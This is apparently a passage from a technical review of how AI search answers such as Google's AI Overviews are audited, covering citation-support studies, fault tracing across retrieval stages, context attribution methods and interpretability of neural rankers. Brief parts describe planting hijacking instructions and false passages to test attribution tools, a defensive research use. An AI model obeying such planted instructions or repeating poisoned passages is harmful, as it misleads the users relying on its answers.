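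Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Users who follow the links will often be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Some answers were wrong even though Google had found the right source. One overview claimed there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to a website that listed him as a member.

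A Google spokesperson quoted in Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* rejected the study, saying it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark "known for being full of errors", and did not reflect what people search for.

When the benchmark's answer is wrong, a correct overview is marked wrong, so Google's true accuracy could be above 91%. But if Oumi used the same questions in both rounds, as the equal totals suggest, these faulty answers can't easily explain the rise from 85%. They also have little effect on the citation result, which depends mainly on the linked pages.

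The objection to an AI grader is partly justified. Agnoli and colleagues found that HallOumi disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 medical statements, and in 16 of those the coders found support that HallOumi had missed. Oumi's figures for missing support are therefore probably too high. As a rough illustration, correcting them with the error rates from the medical sample gives about 20% in October and 48% in February. The correction makes the increase larger, so a grader that was equally strict in both rounds can't explain it. The increase could still be an artefact if HallOumi was stricter with Gemini 3's answers, perhaps because they were longer. People would have to grade a sample from each round to settle that.

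Google is right that the SimpleQA questions are unusual. Ortiz reports that each had to have one indisputable answer that doesn't change over time, and had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, called Google's objection "somewhat valid". The Indian Express was wrong to apply the 9% error rate to all searches when it reported that Google provides tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour. Google handles about 570 million searches an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. If overviews appear on only 13.7% of searches, as they did for the trending queries, the figure drops to 7 million, and even that assumes that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions.

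Google could answer the question by publishing the error rate for a random sample of real searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the company had published no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Queries | Unit counted | Standard | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Atomic claim, excluding advice | Any page cited in the answer backs it | Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% supported |
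| Agnoli and colleagues, citations | Health questions | Paragraph or bullet point | A page linked to that passage backs it | HallOumi | 47% supported, or 57% corrected |
| Agnoli and colleagues, content | Health questions | Whole answer | Physicians' criteria | GPT-4.1 | 38% of points |
| Oumi, accuracy | SimpleQA questions | Whole answer | Benchmark's answer | HallOumi | 91% correct |
| Oumi, citations | SimpleQA questions | Correct answer | Linked pages fully back it | HallOumi | 44% supported |
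| Hu and colleagues | Baby care and pregnancy questions | Pair of answers | No conflict with the featured snippet | People | 68% consistent |

The 89% and 47% figures are the hardest to reconcile, since both measure whether citations support what Google wrote. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were more complex, which seems to explain only a little of the gap, because support was still only 49.9% on their shorter, single-message questions. The subject doesn't explain it either, since health had the best support of any category in the trending queries, at 94.8%, although from only 74 overviews.

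The standards probably matter more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the answer, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from pages linked to the passage being checked. HallOumi also had to find support for a whole sentence within one stretch of text, so it would reject a sentence that combined facts from two pages. The judge can't account for the whole difference, though, because human coders found support for only 67 of the 100 medical statements they checked. Both teams have published their data and code, so someone could run both methods on the same saved answers and measure how much each choice contributes to the difference.

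### Correct answers with poor citations

Agnoli and colleagues found practically no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and its score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). They had expected better-supported overviews to be better answers. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

One possible explanation is that the model answers mostly from what it learned in training. Another is that the system writes the answer first and then looks for pages that agree with it. Google says its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response, which is compatible with the second explanation but doesn't establish it.

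The researchers' quality measure may also hide a relationship. Most of the lost points were for missing content, which a citation check can't detect. HallOumi scored only three or four statements per overview on average, so a few wrong verdicts could change an overview's support rate considerably.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieved pages. If the answers hardly changed, the pages would have contributed little. Google could run that test on the system itself and check its logs to see which pages the model had received before it wrote each sentence.

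## Tracing a bad result to the stage that caused it

When an audit finds a bad result, operators can replay the query and look at the output of each stage to work out which one caused it. Google's method became public when notes of interviews with two of its engineers became exhibits in the US government's antitrust case over its search business.

### Google's debugging tool

The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes a demonstration in which Nayak searched for "james allan umass" and opened an internal debugging tool. James Allan, a professor and expert in the case, was on the call. The tool showed how the system had interpreted the query. For example, the system had rewritten "umass" as "University of Massachusetts" and allowed for "Allan" being spelled "Allen". The tool also displayed a table of the ten ordinary results, with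 a score for each main signal and a total called "Final IR", and could compare any two results signal by signal.

Google computes more than 100 raw signals and combines them into these main signals by taking a weighted sum of their logarithms. It designs every signal so that a higher value always moves a page in the same direction. An engineer who changes one signal can therefore predict whether a page will rise or fall.

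Another Google engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim, said that Google hand-crafts almost every signal so that it knows what to fix if anything breaks (U.S. Department of Justice, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim*, 2025). He said that Microsoft builds very complex systems with machine learning, which makes faults hard to locate, and that deep learning has made this worse. The exceptions he named to hand-crafting at Google were RankBrain and DeepRank, which use language models. A related system, eDeepRank, is meant to split such signals into parts that engineers can understand.

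A "hand-crafted" signal can pick up errors from data. Engineers occasionally set the midpoint of a signal's curve by hand, but for most signals they fit the curve to data such as page content, clicks and raters' grades.

These statements also come from a litigant. Google was resisting proposals to make it share search data with competitors, and its lawyers were on both calls. Google benefited from describing its signals as the product of years of skilled work that rivals could easily copy from the data. Kim's account of Microsoft also comes from a competitor.

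Even if "almost every signal" is accurate, it doesn't show how much each signal affects rankings. A few learned signals could affect more rankings than a hundred hand-crafted ones, and Nayak's notes describe another learned signal, RankEmbed, as one of Google's primary signals. Nayak also said that Google was rethinking its search stack "from the ground-up" and giving language models a more prominent role. The tool he demonstrated may therefore explain less of today's rankings than it did then.

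### Comparing two pages by signal

Suppose a search engine ranks a shop's herbicide page (A) above a better gardening guide (B), and calculates scores with this invented formula:

$$\text{score}=\ln(\text{topicality})+0.5\,\ln(\text{clicks})+\ln(\text{quality})$$

| Signal | Page A | Page B | Added to A's score | Added to B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topicality | 8 | 6 | 2.08 | 1.79 | +0.29 |
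| Clicks | 200 | 10 | 2.65 | 1.15 | +1.50 |
| Quality | 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 2.20 | −1.50 |
| Total | | | 5.42 | 5.14 | +0.28 |

Page A has 20 times as many clicks as page B, which raises A's score enough to cancel almost all of B's advantage in quality. If the engineer caps clicks at 100, A's score falls to 5.08 and B moves into first place. Any cap below about 114 would also put B first.

But the comparison doesn't prove that the click signal is at fault. Page B would also win if its topicality were 8 instead of 6, or if the weight on quality were 1.2 instead of 1. The engineer has to check the data behind each number. Perhaps A got its clicks mainly because it was already in first place, or perhaps B uses the word "turf" throughout and the topicality signal doesn't connect it with "lawn". These faults need different corrections, although the table would look the same.

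Comparing two pages' scores also can't reveal a signal that nobody has built. One of Google's signals was based partly on how many other pages linked to a page. According to Kim, content farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. These farms exposed the weakness of Google's signals at the time. An engineer comparing a farm's page with a better one might have found that every score was calculated correctly but the pages were still in the wrong order. Google had to develop new quality signals.

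When the displayed order differs from the order of the total scores, an engineer at Google would look for the cause in the re-ranking components, called "twiddlers". If a neural ranker produces the total score, there may be no separate signals to compare, and the engineer needs other ways to explain the score.

### A fault tree for answers

An answer system can go wrong before any page gets a score or after the right page has reached the model. Suppose a user asks how long to keep pets off a lawn after applying a weedkiller. The manufacturer's label says 48 hours, but the system answers 24. The operator can test each possible cause by replacing only one stage's output with a version known to be correct and running the query again.

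| Possible fault | Test | Sign of this fault |
|---|---|---|
| The label was not in the index | Add it to the index | The answer changes to 48 |
| Retrieval missed the label | Add it to the candidate pages | The answer changes to 48 |
| The label ranked too low to reach the model | Move it to the top | The answer changes to 48 |
| The page the model used was wrong | Correct the number on that page | The answer changes to 48 |
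| The model merged two sources | Remove the page about another product | The answer changes to 48 |
| The model misread the label | Supply the label alone, then change its number to 72 | The answer is wrong both times but changes with the label |
| The model ignored the label | Supply the label alone, then change its number to 72 | The answer stays at 24 |

Several tests may correct the same answer. For example, if the label was missing from the index, adding it directly to the candidate pages will also correct the answer. The operator should therefore check the logs for the earliest stage where the label was missing.

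Replacing one stage at a time can also miss a fault when two stages are faulty. Suppose retrieval missed the label and the model would have misread it anyway. Adding the label to the candidates leaves the answer wrong, so the operator might conclude that retrieval was working. It is safer to test the model first by giving it only the correct passage. If the answer is still wrong, the model has a fault, whether or not the earlier stages do too. If the answer is right, the operator can restore the real output of the earlier stages one by one until the error returns.

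Each test needs several runs because the model's replies vary. If the system gives the wrong answer in 3 runs out of 10, it will still give nine correct answers in a row about 4% of the time after a replacement that has no effect.

Tracing can be partly automated. *MemTrace* (2026) presents a tool that traces errors in systems that store and look up information for a language model, including retrieval-augmented ones. The tool was substantially faster and cheaper than experts tracing errors by hand. A variant that searches the system's record of operations used 15% as many tokens and 29% as much time on systems with long contexts. Before relying on such a tool, an operator should plant known faults and count how many it assigns to the right stage.

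### Placing real AI Overview errors

An AI Overview once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a joke Reddit comment among the texts given to the model. The error belongs under "the page was wrong", but ranking was arguably at fault too, because a serious cooking page in place of the joke would probably have prevented the error.

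The overviews that got Yo-Yo Ma's Hall of Fame membership and Artemis II's route wrong are harder to trace to one stage. Each contradicted a page it cited, so the model seems to have misread or ignored the page. But if the system found that page only after the model had written the false sentence, retrieval caused the error. Only a log of the model's input when it wrote the sentence could settle this.

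In the overview about Coachella tickets, the unsupported name AXS may have come from what the model learned in training or from a page that the system retrieved but didn't cite.

None of these errors clearly belongs in the first three rows of the table, because an outsider can't see whether a page was missing from the index or the candidates. Retrieval faults are probably more common for unusual questions. According to Nayak's notes, RankEmbed, which Google can use for retrieval, performs well on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones.

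### Finding the passages behind a sentence

When a model has received dozens of passages, an operator needs to know which ones led to a particular sentence. The simplest test, called leave-one-out, is to remove one passage at a time and see whether the model becomes less likely to write the sentence. It fails when passages repeat each other. If two forum posts both contain "24 hours", removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both appear unimportant.

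Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that removes many passages at once. It has four steps.

1. Split the retrieved text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random set of sources to remove, with each having a 50% chance of removal.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would write the original sentence from the remaining sources.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different random sets, then fit a formula that predicts the probability from the sources present.

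The formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_dv_d$$

where *p* is the probability of the sentence, *b* is a constant, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if not. The weight *w*ᵢ is that source's attribution score. Suppose the model has a 90% probability of writing "24 hours" when a certain forum post is present and 20% when it isn't, with everything else the same. The left side of the formula is 2.20 in one case and −1.39 in the other, so the post's weight is about 3.6. The label would probably get a negative weight, because removing it makes "24 hours" more likely.

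In one of the paper's examples, the text had 98 sentences and the method used only 32 random removals. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses lasso, which penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which was often true in the paper's experiments.

Researchers tested ContextCite on two small language models with questions and news summaries. With 32 removals, it identified influential sentences at least as well as leave-one-out and methods based on the model's attention or on similarity in meaning. When they hid an instruction in the text to hijack the model's reply, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

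ContextCite's scores measure what caused the model to write a sentence, which can differ from what supports the sentence. If the model misread the label, a search for supporting text might find nothing, but ContextCite could still point to the label. ContextCite is therefore more useful than a citation check for tracing errors.

### Accuracy and cost of later methods

To compare attribution methods, researchers need cases where they already know the cause. Wang and colleagues planted five false passages for each question in a large collection, retrieved 50 passages, and used answers in which the model had repeated the false claim. Each method then had to pick out the five passages most responsible. TracLLM, their own method, divides the passages into groups, discards the groups with the least influence, and splits the rest until single passages remain. These are their results for one set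 of questions with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Planted passages found | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 33 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 74% | 0.9 |
| ContextCite | 83% | 180 |
| Supplying each passage alone | 87% | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144 |

ContextCite would normally take less computing time than it did here, because the researchers gave it 500 removals to match TracLLM's time. The faster method of supplying each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM, but it had an advantage in this test because each false passage could usually produce the error by itself. When the researchers planted two passages that misled GPT-4o-mini only in combination, the single-passage method found 36% of them and TracLLM found 91%. An operator could try the single-passage method first and use a slower one if no single passage reproduces the error.

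Newer methods save time by using the weights the model's attention heads give each token. Averaging all of these weights is unreliable. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) averages only the highest weights in each passage and repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, so that similar passages don't split the model's attention between them. On one dataset, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds per answer instead of more than 100.

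*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that learns which attention heads are reliable for attribution. Its attributions were about as good as those from ContextCite with many removals, but took less than half the time of running the model once. Training AT2 takes roughly 64,000 runs. If ContextCite needs 32 runs for each sentence, AT2 requires less total computation after about 2,000 sentences. AT2 would therefore suit an operator who checks answers every day better than one investigating a single complaint.

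In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) returned to removing one sentence at a time, but measured the change in the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, including those it didn't write. Their method, ARC-JSD, was on average about 10.7% more accurate than earlier ones at finding the most relevant sentence, and up to three times faster. For long texts, ContextCite with 32 removals needed less compute but was less accurate. ARC-JSD probably still has trouble with repeated facts, since removing one copy leaves the others in place.

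These results can't be ranked against each other, because the researchers used different models, texts and measures. The tests with planted passages may also be too easy, because an attacker writes a false passage to control the answer, while a real error may come from a vague sentence that influences the model only slightly. Operators should test a method on their own past errors whose causes they have confirmed by replacing stages.

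### Citations to pages the model did not use

The link beside a false sentence can mislead someone looking for the cause of the error. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to add a citation to a short factual answer. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values between the two runs to see which affected the decision. The decision depended heavily on simple cues, such as whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, so citing may be partly separate from answering.

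When the researchers amplified the components involved in citing by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. An operator could therefore make a model cite more without making it use its sources more. The study covered only one model and mostly simple questions, and larger systems may work differently.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory despite having the right passages. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory.

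In six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from the model's memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims that came from the passages.

The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For one model, the share of answers that came from memory was 4.6% for shifts of 2 to 5 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. A model may use a passage and still not repeat an implausible date, so the higher figure probably overstates how often it answers without using the passage. An earlier version of the experiment left the original date in the passages' titles, where it was still available to the models, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

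The experiment also shows a weakness in the proposal to compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieved pages. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that one model could produce without any passages. When the model received passages with a changed number, it gave the changed number in 191 cases. So an answer that stays the same without its sources doesn't prove that the model ignored them. Changing a fact in the sources is a better test than removing them.

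Automated checks did not detect claims that a model made from memory. ContextCite's scores separated these claims from the others no better than chance in the one model tested. Four models that judge whether a passage supports a claim also did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks can't work because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is true in ordinary use, when the passage contains the date the model remembers, but the altered passages in the experiment contradicted the claims from memory, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result suggests that these checkers are also bad at detecting a changed number, a serious weakness in any audit of citation support.

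### What an outside auditor can do without logs

An outside auditor can't compare two pages signal by signal, because the scores are not public. Kim mentioned a leak of internal documents that named some components of Google's ranking system, but said the documents lacked details of the curves and thresholds. An auditor who has read them might know that a click signal exists but be unable to calculate how much it added to page A's score.

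With an answer system, the auditor can test parts of the fault tree. If a search for a page's exact title finds the page, it is in the index, but a failed search proves little. The auditor can compare the answer with saved copies of the cited pages. If a cited page contains the same error, that page is a likely cause. If all the cited pages are right, the error may have come from the model or from a page that the system used but didn't cite. The auditor usually can't tell which, because the public product doesn't show the model's full input or let anyone remove a passage from it.

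An auditor can work around this by giving the saved pages to another model and checking whether it makes the same mistake. Wang, Geng and colleagues suggest using an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B for attribution when the original model is closed. However, *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller stand-in models gave attributions less faithful to the target model's. If the stand-in repeats the error, the auditor has shown that the pages can cause it, but not that they did so in the original system.

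If the operator sells access to its model, the auditor can supply passages directly and remove them one by one. This works even if the model doesn't reveal its probabilities. For GPT-4o-mini, TracLLM compared the wording of the replies instead. But the search product may use a different version of the model, with instructions and passages the auditor has never seen.

An auditor with a website can also change a fact at the source. They could publish a page about an invented weedkiller with a waiting time of 40 hours, wait for the answer system to cite it, and then change the time to 60. The product doesn't exist, so the model can't have learned about it in training. If the answer changes to 60, the system has read the new version of the page. If it stays at 40, the system may be using an old copy, and the auditor would need the operator's help to tell whether the index or a saved answer is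 out of date.

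## Explaining what the learned model did

Suppose an operator has traced a bad result to a neural re-ranking model. For the query "remove weeds without chemicals", retrieval found a good guide to hand-weeding, but the re-ranker put a herbicide advertisement above it. The operator has only a single score for each page, with no table of signals to compare. Researchers have developed ways to find out which words produced a score, which rules a model follows and which parts of the network are responsible for the score.

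### Which words raised the score

An attribution method gives each word in a page a share of the page's score. The simplest one uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. But a word's effect may depend on other words or level off, and a gradient measured at one point misses this. Integrated gradients starts from an empty version of the page, turns it gradually into the real one, and averages the gradient along the way:

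$$\text{attribution}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the score, *x*ᵢ is the value representing word *i*, and *x*′ᵢ is its value in the empty version, called the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the page's score and the baseline's.

Take an invented re-ranker that checks a page for three words, counting each as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

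$$\text{score}=2\,\text{weeds}+3\,\text{weeds}\cdot\text{chemicals}+2\,\text{weeds}\cdot\text{hand}$$

The model scores a page higher for containing "chemicals", because the word matches the query, but ignores "without". The advertisement contains "weeds" and "chemicals" and scores 5, while the guide contains "weeds" and "hand" and scores 4.

| Word | Advertisement | Guide | Advertisement's lead |
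|---|---|---|---|
| weeds | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| chemicals | 1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| hand | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |

The gradient for "chemicals" is three times the value of "weeds". That value rises from 0 to 1 along the path, so the gradient averages 1.5. This is more than the advertisement's whole lead, which points to the fault. The half point for "weeds" is less informative. Both pages contain the word, and the difference arises because the method splits each joint effect evenly between two words and the joint effect is larger in the advertisement. Gradients measured only at the finished page would give "weeds" 5 and "chemicals" 3, a total of 8 for a page that scored 5.

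Yüksel (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*, applied integrated gradients to bi-encoders, which embed queries and pages separately. The baseline replaced either the query or the page with meaningless padding and left the other intact. To explain a whole ranking, Yüksel added up each word's attributions over the top 25 pages. Yüksel compared a general retriever with versions adapted to finance and to COVID-19 research. On the COVID-19 collection, page titles had negative attributions in the general model and positive ones in the adapted model, which makes sense because the adapted model's training texts began with their titles.

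Other results were harder to interpret. For a question about complications of COVID-19, adaptation reduced the attribution to "complications" and increased the attribution to "what". The adapted model may respond to "what", or the attribution method may be misleading. The attributions alone don't show which.

### Shapley values for a ranking

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among the words. Each word's value is the average of what it adds when the words are added one at a time, in every possible order. In the advertisement, "weeds" adds 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. Integrated gradients gives the same figure here, but the two methods can differ on more complicated models. Twenty words have more than a million possible subsets, so for real pages the software has to estimate the values from a sample.

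To explain an order instead of a score, the auditor can divide among the signals a number that depends only on the order. In the earlier example, a shop's page led a gardening guide by 0.29 on topicality and 1.50 on clicks, and trailed by slightly over 1.50 on quality. The number can be 1 when the shop comes first, −1 when the guide does, and 0 for a tie.

| Signals used | First place | Value |
|---|---|---|
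| None | Tie | 0 |
| Topicality | Shop | 1 |
| Clicks | Shop | 1 |
| Quality | Guide | −1 |
| Topicality and clicks | Shop | 1 |
| Topicality and quality | Guide | −1 |
| Clicks and quality | Guide | −1 |
| All three | Shop | 1 |

Averaging over the six orders in which the signals can be added gives Shapley values of 1 for topicality, 1 for clicks and −1 for quality. Clicks moved the score about five times as much as topicality, but the two get equal credit because the shop needs both to overcome its poor quality. An engineer deciding what to change would learn more from the scores, while a shop owner asking why the shop came first might prefer the Shapley values. For a longer list, the value of a set of signals could be Kendall's tau between the ranking those signals produce and the ranking all the signals produce.

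### The smallest edit that changes a rank

An auditor can also look for the smallest edit that changes a page's rank. Deleting "chemicals" from the advertisement cuts its score from 5 to 2 and puts the guide first. For a real page, software can delete each sentence in turn, then each pair of sentences, and rerun the ranker each time. A page of 20 sentences takes up to 210 runs. The auditor needs a way to submit edited pages, but no access to the model's internals.

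Anyone with the same access can check the result by repeating the edit. But the result may not suggest a sensible correction. Adding "chemicals" to the hand-weeding guide would also put it first, with a score of 7, and site owners who learned this would stuff the word into their pages. The biography that Rezk and colleagues planted in their workshops rose in the same way. Several equally small edits may also change a page's rank, and reporting only one would make the cause look simpler than it is.

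### Testing an explanation for faithfulness

People readily accept an explanation that highlights sensible words, so an auditor has to test its faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the model computed. The usual test is to delete the words with the highest attributions, run the model again, and compare the drop in score with the drop from deleting the same number of random words. The explanation of the invented re-ranker passes this test. Deleting "weeds" from the advertisement cuts the score by 5 and deleting "chemicals" cuts it by 3, which matches the order of their attributions.

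Deletion can mislead, though, because a page with gaps in its sentences looks unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Deletion can also miss a word's effect when the page repeats the same information, as in the leave-one-out test. In a stricter test, researchers plant a known cause, for example by training a copy of the model to favour one unusual word, and check whether the attribution method finds it. Yüksel examined a small sample of queries by eye, noting that researchers have no standard quantitative test for attributions from integrated gradients.

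Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. For "chemicals" in the advertisement, deletion gives 3 because it assigns the word the whole joint effect with "weeds", while integrated gradients gives 1.5 because it splits that effect between the two words. If the baseline already contained "weeds", integrated gradients would also give 3, so an attribution is incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

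Attribution methods can disagree substantially about large models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two such methods to score the internal components of language models. For the same example, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

### Testing a ranker against rules

Attribution explains one score at a time. To learn how a ranker behaves in general, researchers test it against retrieval axioms, which are rules that a good ranking should obey. Three of them concern word counts and length:

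- TFC1: for a one-word query and two pages of equal length, the page with more occurrences of the word should score higher.
- TFC2: each additional occurrence should add less than the one before.
- LNC1: adding a word that isn't in the query should not raise a page's score.

BM25, the word-matching formula, follows the first two by design. With the settings used earlier, the first occurrence of a word adds its full rarity weight to the score, the second adds 0.38 of that weight, and the third adds 0.20. A neural ranker is not guaranteed to follow them. An auditor who can submit pages and see their scores can create thousands of test pairs by inserting words, without paying anyone to grade them.

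van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, ran such tests on TAS-B, a small bi-encoder. They appended a query word to a page several times and checked whether one more occurrence raised the score. When the page already had one appended copy, another copy lowered the score in about 8% of pairs. With ten copies the share was 39%, and it stayed near that level as they added more.

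That clearly violates TFC1, but it is hardly a fault, because a page ending in "weeds" eleven times is probably spam and users wouldn't want its score to keep rising. The 8% matters more. It may understate the problem for ordinary queries, because the experiment used 100 queries for which adding a word had an unusually large effect.

TAS-B also handles document length poorly. In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) cite earlier work in which BM25 followed LNC1 almost perfectly and TAS-B often violated it. In their own tests, adding one irrelevant word did not reliably lower a page's score, so they had to double the page's length with copies of "guantanamo", a word that appeared nowhere in the queries or pages.

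An operator can write new rules for a specific complaint. For the herbicide fault, the rule might be that adding "without chemicals" to a query about weeds must not move a herbicide page up the ranking. A violation would confirm that the fault is general but would not show where in the model it arises.

### Activation patching on two pages

Activation patching can locate a behaviour inside a network by copying internal values from one run into another. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) adapts the method from language models to retrieval and tests it on TAS-B. In one example, the query is "average snowfall nyc" and the page reads "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." The method requires two versions of the page, one with "snowfall" added at the end and one with the filler word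 "a" added instead, so that both have the same length and their words line up.

1. Run the model on the version with the filler and record the score. Suppose it is 80.
2. Run it on the version with the extra "snowfall", record the score, say 84, and save all the activations.
3. Run the filler version again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved value from step 2. Suppose the score is now 83.
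4. Calculate how much of the difference the replacement restored:

$$\text{impact}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{extra}}-s_{\text{filler}}}=\frac{83-80}{84-80}=0.75$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every head, layer or word position, and average the results over many pages.

An impact of 1 means the replaced activation restores the whole effect of the extra word, and 0 means it restores none. The figure becomes unreliable when the two versions have almost the same score. If the scores were 80 and 80.1, a change of 0.3 from the patch would give an impact of 3.

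Chen and colleagues took about 6,800 queries from MS MARCO, a public search dataset, and added a word to each of the top 100 pages for each query. They kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most. TAS-B has six layers with 12 attention heads each, and four heads stood out: 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0. Patching these four restored slightly more than the full effect of the extra word.

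The two earlier heads mainly drew information from other occurrences of the same word, as expected of a component that counts repetitions. The researchers suggest that the two later heads combine this count with other evidence of relevance, but they did not test this in detail. In the last two layers, the information moved to a marker at the start of the text, from which TAS-B takes the page's embedding. When the researchers disabled the four heads by setting their outputs to zero or to an average, performance fell significantly.

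The heads had a strong effect on the top 10% of pages for each query and almost none on the bottom 10%. They seem to amplify a match that other parts of the model have already found. An operator who disabled them to stop keyword stuffing would therefore mainly affect the pages that users see.

### What the 2025 reproductions found

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiment in 2025. Both confirmed that TAS-B tracks how often a query word occurs and gathers this information at the start marker in the later layers. The results for individual attention heads replicated less well.

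| Test on TAS-B | Chen and colleagues | Savolainen and colleagues | van Marken and Petcu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word added at the end, English | Heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 | The same four | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 |
| Word added at the start, English | No results for heads | Impacts near zero, lowest for three of the four | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, with negative impacts |
| Spanish and Chinese | Not tested | No head stood out | Not tested |

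van Marken and Petcu discovered that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place, although the paper described it correctly. With the filler in the right place, head 3.8 no longer stood out. Most of the influence also moved from earlier occurrences of the word to the added one. Savolainen and colleagues used the original team's finished dataset, so their agreement on all four heads may reflect the same mistake.

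The correction also affects another of Chen and colleagues' results. When they replaced a query word throughout each page instead of adding one, they found no important heads, and they thought this might be because the heads only amplify existing relevance. Van Marken and Petcu found a simpler explanation. Only about 10% of the pages contained the chosen word, so the two versions of every other page were identical and had the same score, which makes the impact formula divide by zero.

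Savolainen and colleagues used Spanish and Chinese translations of MS MARCO and saw roughly the same pattern across word positions, but no attention head had a large impact in either language. They suggest that the model, pre-trained on English, never developed clear attention patterns for other languages. If so, a repair to heads 0.9 and 1.6 that works in English could have no effect in Spanish.

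van Marken and Petcu also looked for heads that follow TFC2. They found two with negative impacts, 1.0 and 1.9, and two with mostly positive ones, 0.9 and 1.6. The size of the impacts followed a logarithmic curve as the word became more frequent, which they interpret as evidence that the heads follow the axiom. But the curve covers only five frequencies, and the researchers first removed every pair that broke TFC1. The impact formula also divides by a difference in scores that shrinks as the word becomes more frequent, which could account for some of the increase.

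*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents software that runs these experiments on both bi-encoders and cross-encoders, which read a query and page together. In a demonstration, Parry and colleagues inserted query words into 1,000 texts sampled from two public test collections. In the bi-encoder, the effect was spread across heads, none of which responded strongly, while in the cross-encoder several heads responded consistently, mostly in the final layers. Chen and colleagues may have found such distinct heads partly because they chose the queries with the largest effects.

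Most re-rankers are cross-encoders, so that result is encouraging for diagnosing the herbicide fault. The operator could run the model on the advertisement paired with "remove weeds with chemicals" and then with "remove weeds without chemicals", and patch activations between the two runs. However, patching can only locate computations that the model performs. If the model has not learned to distinguish the two queries and gives both the same score, there is no difference to restore.

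### Rewriting embeddings as named features

An embedding is hard to read because each of its numbers contributes to many meanings at once. A sparse autoencoder rewrites it as a short list of active features chosen from a very large set. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders on a bi-encoder called SimLM, using its embeddings of 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. An encoder turns the embedding *h* into feature values *z*, and a decoder turns these back into an approximate embedding:

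$$z=\text{BatchTopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the *W* and *b* values to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the error in the rewritten embedding, and the second penalizes features that never become active. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, leaving an average of *k* active per text. Park and colleagues used 32 times as many features as the embedding has numbers and set *k* between 32 and 128.

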